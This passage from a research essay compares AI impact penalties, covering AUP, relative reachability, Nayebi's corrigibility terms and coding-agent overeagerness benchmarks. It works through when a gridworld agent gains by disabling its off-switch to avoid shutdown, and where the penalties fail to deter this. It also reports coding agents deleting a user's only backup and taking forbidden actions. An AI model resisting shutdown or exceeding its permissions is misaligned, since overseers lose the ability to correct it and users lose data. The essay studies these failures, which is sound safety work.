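The average over all states would also need a substitute, because lists of real numbers can't be counted like the 20 states of the room. The obvious one is an average over a sample, but that depends on how the encoder spreads situations out. An encoder trained to reconstruct images will probably use more of its capacity for a large stain on a carpet than for a thin crack in a vase, because the stain changes more pixels. The size of the damage in the image could then affect the penalty, as the nine positions did.

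For software, the units are easier to name. *Software World Models* (2026) trains an agent to predict the consequences of a change before making it, and measures how many of the affected programs the agent identifies and how many services it leaves broken. The agent's average score, after a deduction for precautions, rose from 0.453 to 0.613 on real software libraries it hadn't trained on. A count of broken services is far easier to interpret than a distance between latent states, but it still depends on how engineers have divided the system. If they split one service into ten that always fail together, the same outage counts as ten broken services instead of one.

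## The off-switch: whose abilities are counted, and in which direction

However engineers describe the states, they also have to decide whether a gain in ability counts as impact or only a loss does. Turner and colleagues built a gridworld called Correction where this choice determines whether an agent accepts being switched off. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square, but the episode ends after two steps unless it disables an off-switch. A yellow light appears one step before the shutdown. The agent can't reach the goal without disabling the switch, so the best it can do is accept the shutdown and fail the task, for a hidden score of 0. If it disables the switch and reaches the goal, the hidden score is −1.

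### Losses only, or all changes

If the agent does nothing in this world, it is switched off and its ability to pursue every auxiliary goal drops to zero. Disabling the switch prevents this drop. Compared with doing nothing, disabling the switch only increases the agent's abilities, so a measure that counts only losses gives a penalty of 0. A measure that counts gains as much as losses gives a large penalty, even if the auxiliary rewards are random, because staying on affects the agent's ability to pursue almost every goal.

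Turner and colleagues point out that nobody minds if an agent gets better at pursuing the right goal. But its designers also have to be able to correct it, and an agent that hides in the factory to avoid shutdown is also only gaining ability. They wanted an agent that accepts shutdown without having a reason to shut itself down. Counting both gains and losses in ability can achieve this, because the penalty is measured against what would happen if the agent did nothing. Staying on therefore counts as a change when doing nothing would lead to shutdown, and switching itself off counts as one when doing nothing would leave it running.

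### A penalty of 1 or 250

Counting all changes is not enough if the comparison looks only one step ahead. Turner and colleagues show this with a single auxiliary reward that gives 1 for every step the agent is on. With γ = 0.996, they compare the two options at the first step as follows:

$$Q(s_1, \text{disable}) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} = 250, \qquad Q(s_1, \varnothing) = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} = 249$$

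The second value is so high because $Q$ assumes the agent pursues the auxiliary reward as well as it can after the no-op. The agent would do nothing for one step and disable the switch on the next, so the penalty is only 1. Strictly, the agent is still on during the no-op, so both values should be 250 and the penalty 0.

An inaction rollout keeps the agent idle until the shutdown has happened. The agent is then on in one simulated future, which is worth 250, and off in the other, which is worth 0, so the penalty is about 250.

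With Turner and colleagues' scaling and their default weight of 0.67, the penalty for disabling the switch is about 0.003 with the one-step comparison and about 0.67 with the rollout. Reaching the goal adds 1 − 0.67 = 0.33 after the penalty for ending the episode. Disabling the switch and finishing therefore yields about 0.33 with the one-step comparison and −0.34 with the rollout, while accepting shutdown yields 0. At weights below about 0.5, the agent would still gain by disabling the switch, even with the rollout.

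### Which agents left the switch alone

Krakovna and colleagues tested their own penalties in the same world. The table shows Turner and colleagues' results, at fixed weights, next to theirs, at the best of eight weights:

| Baseline and direction | Fixed weight | Best of eight weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting state, losses only | not tested | leaves the switch alone |
| Starting state, all changes | disables it | leaves it alone |
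| Inaction, losses only | disables it | disables it |
| Inaction, all changes | leaves it alone | leaves it alone |
| Stepwise with rollouts, losses only | disables it | not tested |
| Stepwise with rollouts, all changes | leaves it alone | not tested |
| Stepwise without rollouts, all changes | disables it | not tested |

The agent penalized using unreachability also left the switch alone when Krakovna and colleagues tested it with the first two baselines. They had no results for the stepwise baseline because their method of computing rollouts assumes a world without chance, and this world involves chance.

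Where both groups tested the inaction baseline, they agree that the direction counted determines the outcome. They disagree about the starting-state baseline. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that their agents didn't disable the switch because doing so is irreversible. Turner and colleagues' agent disabled it unless the penalty weight was above 1. At the start, that agent could still disable the switch, so its abilities were already high and disabling the switch hardly changed them. The weights may explain the disagreement, since Krakovna and colleagues tried values far above 1. But the two groups scaled their penalties differently, so their weights aren't directly comparable.

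Krakovna and colleagues add that their pattern doesn't hold in an older gridworld where an interruption freezes the agent instead of ending the episode. The results therefore also depend on how programmers represent being switched off.

In Correction, the agent is shut down even if it does nothing, whereas people usually switch a machine off because of something it did. Suppose they would leave an idle agent running. The agent then stays on in the inaction baseline, so a shutdown counts as a deviation of 250, which the agent can avoid by disabling the switch. The stepwise baseline penalises resistance once a shutdown is under way. But if the agent disables the switch earlier, when doing nothing would also leave it running, its abilities barely change. Neither baseline deters this early disabling unless an auxiliary reward depends on the switch.

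### What it costs to penalise improvements

Krakovna and colleagues warn that counting all changes can hinder desirable ones. Suppose a plant-watering robot finds a leaking pipe. If it does nothing, the water will destroy 40% of what the robot could achieve in the flat, as measured by its auxiliary rewards. If it closes the valve, a measure that counts only losses gives 0. A measure that counts all changes gives 0.4, which is a penalty of 0.27 at a weight of 0.67. If the owner has set a reward of 0.2 for stopping leaks, the robot closes the valve under the first measure but lets the flat flood under the second.

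AUP mainly penalizes improvements that can't wait. If the robot could fix a jammed cupboard door today or tomorrow, fixing it today barely changes what it can achieve, because AUP already counts what it could do later. The penalty is small for the same reason that the one-step penalty for disabling the switch is small.

Closing the valve and disabling the switch both prevent an event that would have reduced the agent's abilities. If the changes are equally large, a rule based only on losses and gains in those abilities can't permit one action and discourage the other. The actions affect people's options differently, since closing the valve keeps the flat owner's floor dry, while disabling the switch removes a way for the people in charge of the agent to stop it.

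### Other people's abilities

Relative reachability and AUP both measure what the agent itself can do. *Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) argues that an agent should also consider how its actions affect the wellbeing and abilities of others. It cites a remark by Amodei and colleagues that avoiding side effects is a proxy for avoiding harm to others, and that an agent need not avoid a side effect everyone likes.

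In the main example, agents make boxes in a factory that has only one key. An agent that leaves with the key keeps its own options but reduces everyone else's, because only that agent can then enter the factory.

They replace the agent's own abilities with a set $\mathcal{V}$ of value functions that other agents might have, each with a probability $P(V)$. When the agent finishes its task in state $s'$, its reward for the last step is

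$$\alpha_1\, r_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\alpha_2 \sum_{V \in \mathcal{V}} P(V)\, V(s')$$

Here $r_1$ is the agent's ordinary reward, and α₁ and α₂ are the weights on the agent itself and on others. The agent doesn't need information about how many others there are or what actions they can take. The future-task bonus that Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2020 is a special case where γ = 1 and every value function is the agent's own.

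In one experiment, two agents worked in the factory at the same time. The first learned its behaviour and gave the second agent's reward a weight of α₂, while the second followed a fixed routine. Each lost 1 per step, and the second lost a further 100 if it could never get the key:

| Weight on the second agent | What the first agent does | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
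| Below 0.011 | leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| 0.011 to 1 | returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | lets the second agent use the key first | −33 | −25 |

The first agent loses 1 by returning the key, and the second avoids losing 90, so a weight just above 1/90 on the second agent's outcome is enough for the first to return it. If the weight is above 1, the first agent gives up 8 so that the second can gain 8, which doesn't improve the total.

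Giving one party a high weight can also harm another. In a second example, three agents want to reach an exit, and the shortest path crosses a garden whose owner loses 20 each time someone walks through. If the first agent gives the owner a weight of 1, it takes the longer path around the garden. If the weight is 10, it gives up 50 to build a fence, which forces the third agent to take the longer path too.

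These rewards encourage the agent to help as well as to avoid harm. For designers who only want the agent to avoid harm, Alamdari and colleagues replace $V(s')$ with $\min(V(s'), V(s_0))$, so that the agent gets no credit for making others better off than they were at the start. This is a losses-only measure with a starting-state baseline. They acknowledge that an agent could still cause harm and do just enough good to offset it, since each $V$ is a single number. The baseline could also bring back interference. A diner who has just eaten has less reward still to come than one whose sushi is on its way, so the formula could count the meal as a loss. Their example for this formula avoids the problem because the others act only after the agent has finished.

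Measuring people's abilities would distinguish disabling the switch from closing the valve. If one of the value functions represents a person's ability to stop the agent, disabling the switch is a loss to that person, while closing the valve isn't a loss to anyone. A designer could then count only losses and still protect the switch. But this requires a realistic set of value functions, and Alamdari and colleagues left open how to obtain one. They also note that different people's rewards may have very different scales, which makes them hard to add up. And because the agent is penalized for its effects on others only when it finishes, it may have a reason never to finish. They proved that this can't happen if γ = 1, every step gives the agent a negative reward and some policy is certain to finish.

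Turner has argued that an agent can hardly cause a catastrophe for people without gaining power itself, so penalizing the agent's gains in power protects people even if nobody can say who they are or what they want. This is reasonable for large-scale takeovers, but it doesn't cover the factory key, because the agent with the key has gained no ability that it lacked while it was working.

Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, makes the same objection to AUP and the future-task method, which protect the agent's own options. Balogh instead scores each action by the least harm to other people that the agent can still guarantee afterwards, with higher scores for less harm. In one example, a person needs water within two steps and the only water is poisoned. Giving them the poisoned water scores 0, doing another task scores 0.2 because the agent would then be too late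 to help safely, and replacing the water scores 1. If any actions score at least 0.5, the agent must choose one of them, so it replaces the water. A comparison with doing nothing would not have penalized ignoring the request. Balogh's method needs a list of harms and a correct model of what each action leads to, and there is no general result on whether the agent would choose to keep the rule.

*From Emergence to Reversibility* (2026) sets out a research agenda for protecting a supervisor's ways of intervening in a group of agents that depend on each other. As the group grows, the supervisor may lose one of these ways or all of them, or the evidence may not show which has happened. The paper adds that shutting everything down keeps any risk within its limit but provides no service, so a supervisor left with only that option has lost a lot.

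### Where the agent ends

A measure of the agent's own abilities also depends on how the model defines the agent. Suppose a robot hands the factory key to another robot on its team. If the agent is only the first robot, it has lost the ability to enter the factory, but if the agent is the whole team, it can still enter.

Armstrong, in *Subagents and impact measures* (2020), found that penalties of this kind can miss abilities held by a machine separate from the agent.

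Koen Holtman, another AI safety researcher, responded that even people find responsibility hard to assign. If Alice and Bob's son Carl breaks a vase, people rely on complex rules to decide who is responsible, and the answer depends on Carl's age, among other things. Holtman expected that a robust impact measure for complex settings would also have to include details of its environment. Turner replied that simple measures had already scaled to complex environments and that responsibility was a distraction. Turner thought the penalty should concern the agent's own power, so that nobody has to decide which distant effects the agent is responsible for.

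Turner was presumably thinking of the evidence from SafeLife, where AUP worked in worlds with billions of states. But the agent was alone in those worlds, so the experiments couldn't test whether the boundary was in the right place. An approach based on the agent's own power needs that boundary even if it doesn't need a theory of responsibility.

### Separate terms for the switch

Designers can also protect the switch with terms of its own and leave the impact penalty to cover everything else. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, does this to make an agent *corrigible*, meaning that it accepts correction and shutdown. In the simplest version, the agent can act without asking, propose an action and wait for a human's answer, or switch itself off. It maximises a weighted sum of five terms, listed here from the highest weight to the lowest:

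- *Deference* is +1 if the agent waits for an answer and −1 if it acts alone or switches itself off.
- *Switch access* is minus the change in the agent's estimate of whether the off-switch works.
- *Truthfulness* is +1 if everything the agent tells the human is true and −1 otherwise.
- *Low impact* is minus a version of AUP's penalty.
- *Task reward* lies between −B and B.

The weights have to be far enough apart that the lower terms can't outweigh deference. If B = 1 and the smallest nonzero impact penalty is 0.5, weights of 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1 meet Nayebi's conditions. Waiting then scores at least 10 − 6 − 5 − 1 = −2, even if the agent lies, has the largest possible impact and gets the worst task outcome. Acting alone scores at most −10 + 6 + 1 = −3, so the agent always waits.

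The impact term has to work even though the agent can't see the whole state of the world. It therefore compares beliefs:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \Big|\mathbb{E}_{S \sim b}\big[u^{(i)}(S)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{S \sim b'}\big[u^{(i)}(S)\big]\Big|$$

Here $b$ is the agent's current belief about the state, $b'$ is its belief after its action and the human's answer, and the $u^{(i)}$ are $k$ auxiliary rewards between 0 and 1. These rewards apply directly to states, so the formula doesn't measure what the agent could achieve unless a designer builds that into the rewards.

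Nayebi assumes that the no-op leaves the world and the agent's belief unchanged, so the baseline is in effect the present state. The agent can't choose this no-op, which exists only as a reference point in the formula. This baseline causes no problems in a static environment, but on a conveyor belt or a winding road the world changes while the agent waits, and the formula would count those changes as impact. Comparing with the present state also makes a shutdown count as a change, which is why Turner objected when a reader suggested this baseline to Krakovna. In Nayebi's design, the deference term outweighs that effect, so the agent's acceptance of shutdown doesn't depend on AUP.

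Calculating the penalty from the agent's beliefs creates a further difficulty. Suppose the agent is 90% sure that the switch works, then asks the human and becomes certain. If one of the auxiliary rewards is for a working switch, the formula counts a change of 0.1 in that reward, although the switch hasn't changed. Damage that the agent doesn't notice adds no penalty, because the agent's belief stays the same.

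As printed, the term for switch access is always 0. Nayebi counts the switch as working if the human's "off" leads to a shutdown state, but defines shutdown states to include every state that follows the human's "off", so even a switch with a cut wire counts as working. A designer could fix this by defining shutdown states independently of the human's "off". The proof would still assume that waiting never disables the switch, so it wouldn't cover a human who approves an action without knowing that it will cut the wire.

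Nayebi extends the result to many rounds and to agents that learn the five terms imperfectly, but the safety margins then have to exceed everything the agent could gain or lose later. Raising the weight on deference can make the margins large enough only if the discount factor γ is below 0.5, and the corresponding limit for the impact term is at most 1/3. With γ = 0.5, a reward ten steps away counts for less than a thousandth of its value. The agents in the Correction gridworld used γ = 0.996, at which the later rewards in the bound together have 249 times the weight of a single step. When γ is too high for reweighting to work, Nayebi suggests capping rewards, but a cap that shrank all five terms equally wouldn't help, because the margins would shrink by the same factor.

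## Whether the choices can be made without human values

Giving the off-switch its own term in the reward means telling the agent about one thing people value. Researchers had hoped that an impact measure would make this unnecessary. On the podcast AXRP, Krakovna described this hope as "minimalistic value alignment". Human values are complicated, but a general rule such as "have a low impact" might prevent catastrophes even if the agent doesn't do exactly what people want.

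### Objective, safe and useful

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2019 that an impact measure can hardly be objective (not depending on human values), safe (preventing every catastrophe) and useful (still allowing the AI to do worthwhile things) all at once. Shah observed that most proposals aim for objectivity and safety but barely address usefulness, and expected a strong tradeoff.

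The leaking pipe and the off-switch show how the conflict can arise. A measure that counts only losses permits the AI to close the valve, which is useful, but also to disable the switch, which is unsafe. A measure that counts all changes discourages both actions, so it is safer but less useful. Measuring what other people can achieve handles both cases, but somebody has to decide which of their abilities matter, so the measure is no longer objective.

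Shah expects his claim to hold but has not proved it. The people who built the best-known measures largely accept it. Krakovna said on the AXRP podcast that a measure that is both independent of values and useful is probably impossible. Turner has said that the three criteria are about right, and has listed the difficulty of getting useful work from low-impact agents among the reasons for pessimism.

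Krakovna mentioned Armstrong's example of a robot knocking a bucket of water into a swimming pool. Nobody minds if the water is ordinary, but it is a real loss if the water is special and the owner needs it. The two cases are physically almost identical, so a measure can treat them differently only if it includes something about what the owner wants.

### Toxic waste and oxygen

Lindner and colleagues make a similar argument about an AI that runs a chemical plant. It gets a reward for its production rate and a penalty for the mass of waste it releases compared with a plant that isn't running. Some reactions produce toxic waste, and others produce harmless substances such as oxygen.

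Suppose, with invented numbers, that two reactions both earn a reward of 10. One releases 2 tonnes of toxic waste and the other releases 5 tonnes of oxygen. With a penalty weight λ, the totals are:

| Option | Every tonne counts | Only toxic waste counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reaction with toxic waste | 10 − 2λ | 10 − 2λ |
| Reaction with oxygen | 10 − 5λ | 10 |
| Shut down | 0 | 0 |

If every tonne of waste counts, no weight makes the AI choose the clean reaction. The toxic reaction scores higher than the clean one at every positive weight, and above λ = 5 the plant shuts down. If only toxic waste counts, any positive weight makes the AI choose the clean reaction.

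A penalty on change also discourages improvements. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that finds a way to remove carbon dioxide from the air at no cost. The AI should do so, but the penalty discourages it.

AUP can avoid both mistakes if its auxiliary rewards reflect what people value. Random rewards may not be enough, because the plant's controller can still open valves after the river is poisoned. The poisoning reduces what the controller could achieve only if an auxiliary reward depends on the river. Lindner and colleagues conclude that AUP lets designers specify values but doesn't help find them, and that designers can get these rewards wrong just like any others.

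### Filtering out what the agent did not cause

Krakovna replied that a baseline only has to filter out what the agent did not cause, which is a causal question rather than one about values. On this view, values enter only at a few known points. One is the description of states, which she thought should be as coarse as possible while capturing every difference people care about. It might distinguish green vases from red ones but ignore the positions of their molecules. A household robot might learn such features from the tasks people give it, although she had not tried this. Another point is the weight on each option the agent could lose. She was not certain that learning these is easier than learning human values in general, but she expected a separate term for low impact to make the reward function easier to interpret.

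This answer works well for events the agent had no part in, but it has difficulty with events the agent caused. AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, asked about an AI that finds a cure for cancer, after which people live longer and do things they otherwise would not have done. Compared with inaction, these are all effects of the AI, and so is the pollution from a nuclear power plant that an AI has built. People want the AI to clean up the pollution and leave the longer lives alone, but a causal filter puts both in the same category. Krakovna replied that separating them might take information about human preferences, and that she had no good answer.

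### Keeping many goals within reach

Turner replies with the argument behind AUP, which is that an agent that preserves its ability to pursue many goals will tend to stay able to pursue the right one too, so nobody has to identify it. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* argues that guaranteeing an agent pursues the right goal requires inferring what people want, which is impossible without assumptions about how their behaviour reflects their values. It adds that limiting how much the agent's abilities change may be enough to guarantee that the right goal stays achievable.

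An early version of AUP also tried to avoid choosing the goals. Turner's formula summed over every goal that a computer program can express, and each extra bit of program length halved a goal's weight. But program length depends on the programming language. If one language needs 20 more bits than another to express "the vase is whole", the goal's weight is about a million times smaller in the first language. Choosing the language therefore partly determines how much each goal counts, as choosing a list of goals does.

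Turner also argued that an agent can't improve its prospects for its own goal without changing its prospects for some other goal. This supports the claim that the penalty makes the agent safer, since any plan that benefits the agent incurs some penalty. It also explains why the penalty makes the agent less useful, because it applies to beneficial plans too. Some of the help people most want from advanced AI, such as enforcing agreements on dangerous technologies, would change a great deal and so incur a large penalty.

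The argument is more convincing for catastrophes than for ordinary accidents. Suppose an agent has 1,000 equally weighted auxiliary goals. Destroying a city might make 900 of them impossible, an average loss of 0.9. Spilling the special water might ruin one, an average loss of 0.001, and moving a chair could easily get the same score. A designer who only wants to prevent the destruction of cities may therefore not need to know what people value, but protecting the water requires that knowledge.

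Naiff and Goel take a position in between. They think a measure of impact has to derive from human values but should be easier to learn than the values themselves. The measure only has to be accurate for the low-impact actions the agent will take, and it can err on the side of caution. People who disagree about whether an invasion is good can still agree that it is a large change. When they disagree about the size of a change, the agent could use the highest estimate.

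That last rule gives up some usefulness for safety. If each of 100 people objects to a different random 1% of harmless actions, only about 37% of harmless actions draw no objection.

### Reward functions and goals

Turner has since rejected the idea that a reward function specifies an agent's goal, an assumption behind much of this debate, including AUP. In this later view, a reward in training often works more like a learning rate for one piece of data. It affects how an experience changes the network, but the trained agent need not have reward as its goal.

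An agent penalized for each broken vase might learn to value vases, or only to avoid the rooms where it trained. Similarly, putting the rescued vase back would earn the highest score, but a trained agent might not do it.

The objection is weaker for a planner that calculates reward minus penalty for each option and takes the best one, as some of the gridworld agents did. Lindner and colleagues limit their analysis to this kind of problem. They define side effects as effects that would remain even if an oracle found the best possible policy for the given reward.

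A proof that a baseline creates no incentive to interfere is therefore only a reason to expect good behaviour from a trained network. Somebody still has to observe what the agent does and decide which of its changes were unwanted. That decision also requires a standard, so Turner's objection doesn't remove human values from the problem.

### Learning from a room people have arranged

Krakovna ends her slides (Future of Life Institute, 2019) by asking whether measuring side effects is useful at all, or whether an agent could learn to avoid them with people's help.

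The state of the world is one source of evidence about what people value. Lindner and colleagues describe a method by Shah and others, also from 2019, that infers these values by assuming that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. For example, an unbroken vase in the middle of a busy room suggests that people have been walking around it.

A much simplified calculation shows the idea and where it can go wrong. Suppose a robot starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that people care about the vase, then sees that it is still intact after they have crossed the room ten times. Assume that people who care never break it. If indifferent people would break it on half their crossings, it would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving all ten, so the robot should now be 99.9% sure that people care. But if indifferent people would break it on only 5% of crossings,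 it would have a 60% chance of surviving, and the robot should be just 63% sure.

The inference therefore still depends on a baseline of what the room would look like if people had not cared. It also needs a list of features, because the robot can't learn that people protect the vase if its model doesn't include vases. And the method can infer little about things people have never had a chance to affect, such as a bucket that arrived this morning, which looks the same whether or not its water is special.

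The sushi is a harder case. A robot that sees an uneaten dish on the belt might conclude that people want dishes to stay uneaten, just as they want vases to stay intact. To avoid this mistake, it needs a model of how people run a restaurant, so that it can see the dish as one stage in a process. Shah's assumption is close to the one behind the starting-state baseline, but the robot can use evidence about each feature instead of penalizing all change.

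### Asking a supervisor

A robot could also ask a human supervisor which features of its environment it may change. Lindner and colleagues describe work from 2018 and 2020 by Zhang, Durfee and Singh, whose agent does this and chooses its questions to be as informative as possible. If a room has 20 features and the robot's best route would affect only the carpet, the robot needs to ask only about the carpet. If the supervisor says no, it considers another route and asks about whatever that route would change.

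Before a robot can ask "May I change the carpet?", the carpet has to be on the list, and the robot and its supervisor both have to know which condition of the carpet counts as unchanged. If the carpet is fading in the sun, the robot also has to know whether "unchanged" means its present colour or the colour it would have had next month. A supervisor who allows the robot to move the carpet may not have agreed to let it cut the carpet in half.

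Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020) instead learn a separate penalty for side effects. As Balogh describes the method, the agent learns the penalty from feedback but gives its assigned task priority. It reduces side effects only within a *slack*, the loss of task performance that the designer allows. If the short path through the vase earns 1 and the detour earns 0.9, a slack of 0.1 permits the detour and a slack of 0.05 doesn't, however strongly people object to the breakage. Balogh reverses the order, so the agent first rules out actions that would cause unacceptable harm to others and then pursues its task with those that remain.

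Human feedback still depends on a baseline, even if no one states it. A person who marks an action as harmful is comparing its result with something else, perhaps the room as it was before or as a careful cleaner would have left it. Two people making different comparisons will give the agent conflicting feedback. The agent also needs features that let it apply what it learns about one vase to another.

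Lindner and colleagues suggest combining both approaches by treating a high impact score as a reason to ask for feedback, not as a penalty. At the chemical plant, both reactions would prompt a question, and an engineer would approve the oxygen and reject the toxic waste. The score could then be cruder, because a false alarm would only lead to an unnecessary question. But it would still have to be high whenever something serious was about to happen. If the measure missed the special water, the robot would never ask about it.

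### Counting what software agents change unasked

People who measure the behaviour of software agents have to make the same choices. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that write code and can run commands on a user's machine. In one task, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder with five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and one is an old backup with the only copy of some passwords. Three of the four agent programs tested deleted the backup.

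Their benchmark has 500 such tasks. For each one, they listed forbidden actions in advance, and a run counts as overeager if the agent takes at least one of them. They checked 50 verdicts against a human's judgment. The rules had caught every run the human considered overeager, but the human considered 24% of the flagged runs acceptable.

The wording of the request mattered a lot. In a separate set of 76 tasks, each request was written with and without a paragraph stating what the agent was allowed to do. Removing the paragraph raised the overeager rate from 0.0% to 17.1% for one model and from 3.9% to 15.8% for another. But the researchers had picked these tasks by hand, and in the main benchmark, where other details also varied, the difference for the first model was only 2.6 percentage points.

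A follow-up by Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SNARE*, found overeager behaviour in 19.5% of 10,000 runs. It used a broader definition, under which a run also counts if the agent leaves any file added to or missing from the working folder. In effect, this is an impact measure with a starting-state baseline and one kind of feature, which files exist. The table shows both benchmarks' results for the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, in four agent programs:

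| Agent program | Listed actions only | Listed actions or any file added or deleted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 19.6% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 11.2% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 11.0% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 42.8% |

OpenHands goes from the lowest rate to the highest. The follow-up used a broader definition, but it also searched for tasks likely to cause trouble and added pressure, such as a claim that the request was urgent. The search and the pressure applied to all four programs, so the broader definition is probably a large part of the reason. The follow-up acknowledges that it counts files the user would have been happy to have. Because of the search, its rates show how often researchers can provoke the behaviour, not how often it happens in ordinary use.

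Besides listing forbidden actions, one can use tests to decide what was unrequested. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) examined 7,660 successful code changes by 18 models. They removed one block of edits at a time and reran the task's tests. If the tests still passed, they counted the block as unneeded. This compares the agent's program with the same program minus one block, so it needs neither a no-op nor a list of features, but the tests have to cover everything the user wanted.

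On a set of Python tasks, an average of 11% of the code blocks in an agent's change were unneeded, compared with about 14% in human developers' changes to the same programs. The agents therefore did better by 2.3 percentage points. A stricter check also compared the program's behavior, with and without the block, against the developer's own version. Under this check, the agents did worse than the developers by 4.5 points. Whether coding agents make more unneeded changes than people therefore depends on how "unneeded" is defined.

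Removing one block at a time can also mislead. If two blocks each prevent the same error, the tests pass when either one is removed but fail when both are, so this method counts both blocks as unneeded. The same problem arises with the pond with ten pumps, where no single pump makes a difference.

Goel and colleagues reported added tests separately from code, partly because a reviewer may welcome them. That is a judgment about what programmers value, and it affects the result, because tests made up 61% of the extra edits on the Python tasks.

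### Foundational problems or engineering choices

Choosing baselines and features and deciding how to treat changes may be unsolved problems in the theory of agency that every practical penalty inherits. The same choices appear in penalties, in methods that learn from people and in benchmarks with no penalty, which supports this reading. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* has its agent imagine the consequences of its actions for others, but still finds that "good" and "bad" mean nothing without a state to compare with.

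Better prediction doesn't settle the choices either. Even if a robot can predict exactly when the vase will fall off the belt, someone still has to specify whether the fall matters. The breakfast AI became harder to regulate when its predictions improved. Krakovna thinks there may be no elegant baseline, and that designers may have to pick one that is "not too bad in practice".

An engineer can reply that picking one is often enough. Lindner and colleagues describe how a designer can choose a baseline, a deviation measure and a weight, test them in increasingly realistic environments, and correct each weakness. A trading system, for instance, can run on historical prices and then on extreme ones. If an agent only answers customers' emails, the default can be a saved draft and the feature list can be the records it has permission to change. The effect of the permission paragraph in the coding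 tasks supports this approach. Qu and colleagues considered the paragraph a flaw because they were testing whether agents can infer limits, but a designer who knows the limits can write them down.

The engineer is right about systems like these, because the task is known, doing nothing is harmless, people can undo most mistakes, and the tests resemble the work. The engineer is also right about a plant whose reactions chemists have already classified. The penalty is no longer objective in Shah's sense, because the designer has supplied the values, but the people running a chemical plant don't need an objective penalty.

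Even here, testing can't rule out rare accidents. If an agent causes no accidents in 300 representative trials, its designer can be 95% confident that the true accident rate is below 1%. But a rate just under 1% would still produce almost 10,000 accidents in a million runs. Krakovna also worries that a measure that seems to work could create a false sense of security and displace better safeguards.

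The case for a foundational problem is stronger for agents that work for a long time on open-ended tasks. After five years, the inaction baseline is a world where the agent has done nothing for five years, and Krakovna doubts that such a distant world is still relevant. Nobody can list in advance all the features such an agent might affect, or test it in conditions that its own work will create. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) questions whether existing measures can help regulate advanced agents at all, because the measures require observable states and nobody can fully observe the environments where such agents operate.

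Even for these agents, though, a theory of agency would not resolve every difficulty. We could use a complete theory of counterfactuals to work out what happens to the ten pumps if one copy of the AI decides differently, which no survey of human values could tell us. But the theory wouldn't settle whether the belt should carry its load to the end, because that depends on whether the load is a vase or someone's lunch. A coding agent with access to a whole company's systems can face both problems. Its designers can write down the limits they know and have it ask about changes outside them, but they can't test how it will act alongside other agents that don't exist yet.
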